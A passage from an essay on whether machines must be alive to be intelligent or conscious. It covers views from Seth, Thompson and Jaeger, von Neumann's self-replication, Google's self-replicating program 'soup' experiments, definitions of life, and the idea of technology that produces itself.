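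Intelligence is different because it is about doing. Seth says that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be intelligence, and he points out that computers do play chess. He allows that some biological forms of intelligence may always be too hard to simulate well. He thinks an artificial system would have to be alive in some relevant sense to be conscious, though it wouldn't have to be made of carbon compounds.

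The philosopher Evan Thompson ties mind to life more closely. In 2007 he defended a "deep" continuity that includes experience as well as cognition. As Oest explains, Thompson then held that all organisms make sense of their surroundings but that consciousness arose later, with nervous systems. In 2022 he considered whether all life might be sentient, and he admitted a gap between responding to what is good or bad for you and feeling it. A bacterium that swims away from a toxin responds to something bad for it, but we need a further premise to conclude that the toxin feels bad to the bacterium.

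The same gap would exist for machines. If engineers built a robot that had to repair and refuel itself to keep running, some things would be good or bad for it, as sugar and toxins are for a bacterium, but we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything.

### Life as computation

Other researchers accept that life and intelligence are closely connected but draw the opposite conclusion about machines. They start with von Neumann's question from the 1940s of how a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine can build whatever its plan describes. But if the plan is part of the machine, it seems that a complete plan has to include a description of itself, which has to include another description, and so on forever.

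Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan twice. The machine first follows the plan to build a new machine, then copies the plan without interpreting it and puts the copy inside the new machine. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out a detailed version on an imaginary grid of squares, where a fixed rule determines how each square changes based on its neighbours.

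He designed his replicator by hand. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts designs like his with experiments in which replicators arise without a designer. John Koza, for instance, found that a random search could turn up programs that copy themselves.

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known recent experiment, which comes from Google. The experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values were instructions, such as adding one to a number or copying a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then separated the two halves. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Nothing rewarded them for copying themselves or for anything else.

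In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. In one run examined closely, the first lasting replicator appeared after more than 2,300 rounds. Lucky starting conditions can't explain most of the takeovers, because only three soups in a thousand were taken over within 128 rounds, compared with 22 per cent when the researchers planted a replicator. When the researchers switched off random mutation and fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, replicators still took over in about half of the runs. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

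Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can recognise a single replicator before it spreads. The average number of programs they had to check before finding one depended on how they produced the programs:

| How the programs arose | Programs checked before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
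| Entirely random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |

Interaction was better than blind chance at finding replicators, but generating random programs with more instructions worked better still. Changing only a few bytes at a time also worked better than interaction, provided the researchers chose the mix of new bytes well. So interaction isn't an especially good way to find replicators, but they need it to take over, because a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copies.

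Chance can find these replicators because they are very short. In one version of the language, a working copier needs only four bytes. The 2024 team also tried a language called SUBLEQ, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. None ever arose by chance, though one spread when they planted it. The experiments show that copying can begin without anyone designing a copier, but a loop that copies bytes is a long way from intelligence. The researchers also chose the language, and that choice made a great difference, so Deutsch's question of how much the programmer supplied applies here too.

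In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels contrasts Seth's position with that of Agüera y Arcas and his Google colleague James Manyika, who hold that "life is inherently computational". They think organic and inorganic intelligence develop by the same rules. The idea builds on von Neumann's work. To reproduce, a cell must read and carry out stored instructions, as a computer does. An organism also survives better if it can predict where food and danger will be, and prediction is also computation. On this view, brains extend the computation that cells were already doing, and AI extends it further.

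This is strong continuity without weak continuity. Life and mind share a pattern, but the pattern is computational, so silicon can have it too. Someone can therefore believe that intelligence grew out of life, and even that the two are one phenomenon, without concluding that machines can't be intelligent.

Jaeger would object that the programs in the soup lack something essential, because they don't help to make the "hardware" that runs them. Cells do, since their genes specify the enzymes that read the genes. The programs copy their own code, but they don't build the computer or generate its electricity, and they can't repair a failed chip. They therefore reproduce without being autopoietic. The two properties can also be separated in living things, since a mule is autopoietic but almost never reproduces.

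Jaeger also warns against assuming that a process is a computation because we can simulate it. We can simulate the orbit of Mars, but Mars isn't calculating anything. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that everything in nature computes. It works less well for genes, because cells do translate a code, and Jaeger accepts that the code is symbolic in a sense. Some of what cells do is very like computation, while the folding of a protein, which no gene spells out, is more like the orbit of Mars. "Life is inherently computational" goes further than the evidence if it means that life is nothing else. But the case for intelligent machines requires only that the parts of life that matter for intelligence are computational.

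### What counts as alive?

Some people still feel that a machine can't have a mind like ours because it isn't alive. Philosophers call this the biological objection. It has two premises: that a mind like ours requires life, and that machines aren't alive. It wasn't among the nine objections to thinking machines that Alan Turing answered in 1950.

We can answer the argument without deciding which premise is false. Suppose a machine took part in human life for many years, making promises, changing its plans and hoping for things, and these fitted together as they do in a person. If we came to agree that it had a mind like ours, we would have to conclude either that such a mind doesn't require life or that the machine was alive in the sense that matters.

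Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy supports this answer. He wrote that we ascribe sensations only to living human beings and to what behaves like them, and something can behave like a living thing without being one. He also thought that a word such as "hope" applies to a moment only because of the surrounding circumstances. A puppet with a hopeful face isn't hoping, because nothing before or after that moment makes its expression one of hope. An opponent would say that the imagined machine is just a much better puppet. That objection is reasonable if hoping requires a feeling, but less convincing if the question is whether the machine can plan and solve problems.

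The premise that machines aren't alive also depends on what "alive" means, and biologists have no agreed definition. Three common criteria give different results:

| | Produces and maintains itself | Makes copies of itself | Self-sustaining chemical system that can evolve (NASA's working definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mule | Yes | Almost never | Not on its own |
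| Virus | No | Only inside a host cell | Disputed |
| Replicating program | No | Yes | No, because it isn't chemical |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat the appearance of self-replicators as a reasonable boundary between "pre-life" and "life", so their programs would count as alive. Seth leaves open what counts as a living system. "Alive" is therefore vague in much the same way as "AGI", though some cases are clear. A language model on a server is not alive by any of these criteria, since people build its hardware and make its copies. A network of robots that built and repaired one another would be harder to classify. We might know exactly what it could do and still disagree about whether it was alive, and it would be strange to have to settle that before deciding whether it was intelligent.

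A definition might not explain life either. In 2016 the physicists Sara Walker and Paul Davies proposed a "hard problem of life", named after Chalmers's hard problem of consciousness. The problem is how information can affect the physical world. Two strands of DNA can contain the same chemical units in different orders, and the order makes a big difference to the cell. Walker and Davies suspect that known physical principles can't fully explain this.

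Even if life and intelligence both depend on unknown physical principles, that doesn't give us a reason to think that AGI has to wait for a theory of life. Ordinary computers also raise the question of how information can affect matter. Changing one character in a program can change everything a printer prints, and engineers can trace each step from the character to the ink. Perhaps that is all the explanation we need, in which case the problem isn't so hard. If we need more, people have been building computers for decades without it.

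### Technology that makes itself

Autopoiesis may be more useful for describing a possible future than for defining intelligence. Elias finds "technological singularity" too imprecise and suggests talking instead about the moment when technology starts to produce itself. His test is whether technology would keep working and improving if everyone disappeared. At present it wouldn't, because data centres would rust, factories would stop, and Waymo's driverless cars would run out of charge.

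This is close to the milestone that Toner calls self-sufficient AI, and it is easier to check than a singularity. It has borderline cases too, such as machines that could run power stations for twenty years but couldn't make new chips. It also differs from an intelligence explosion. Bacteria have produced themselves for billions of years without becoming intelligent, so self-producing machines might not be very intelligent or improve very fast.

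Even if technology went on relying on people, they wouldn't necessarily be in charge. Elias compares the position people might be in to that of the bacteria in our gut. We would struggle to survive without these bacteria, and they affect our moods and appetites, but they don't decide where we go.
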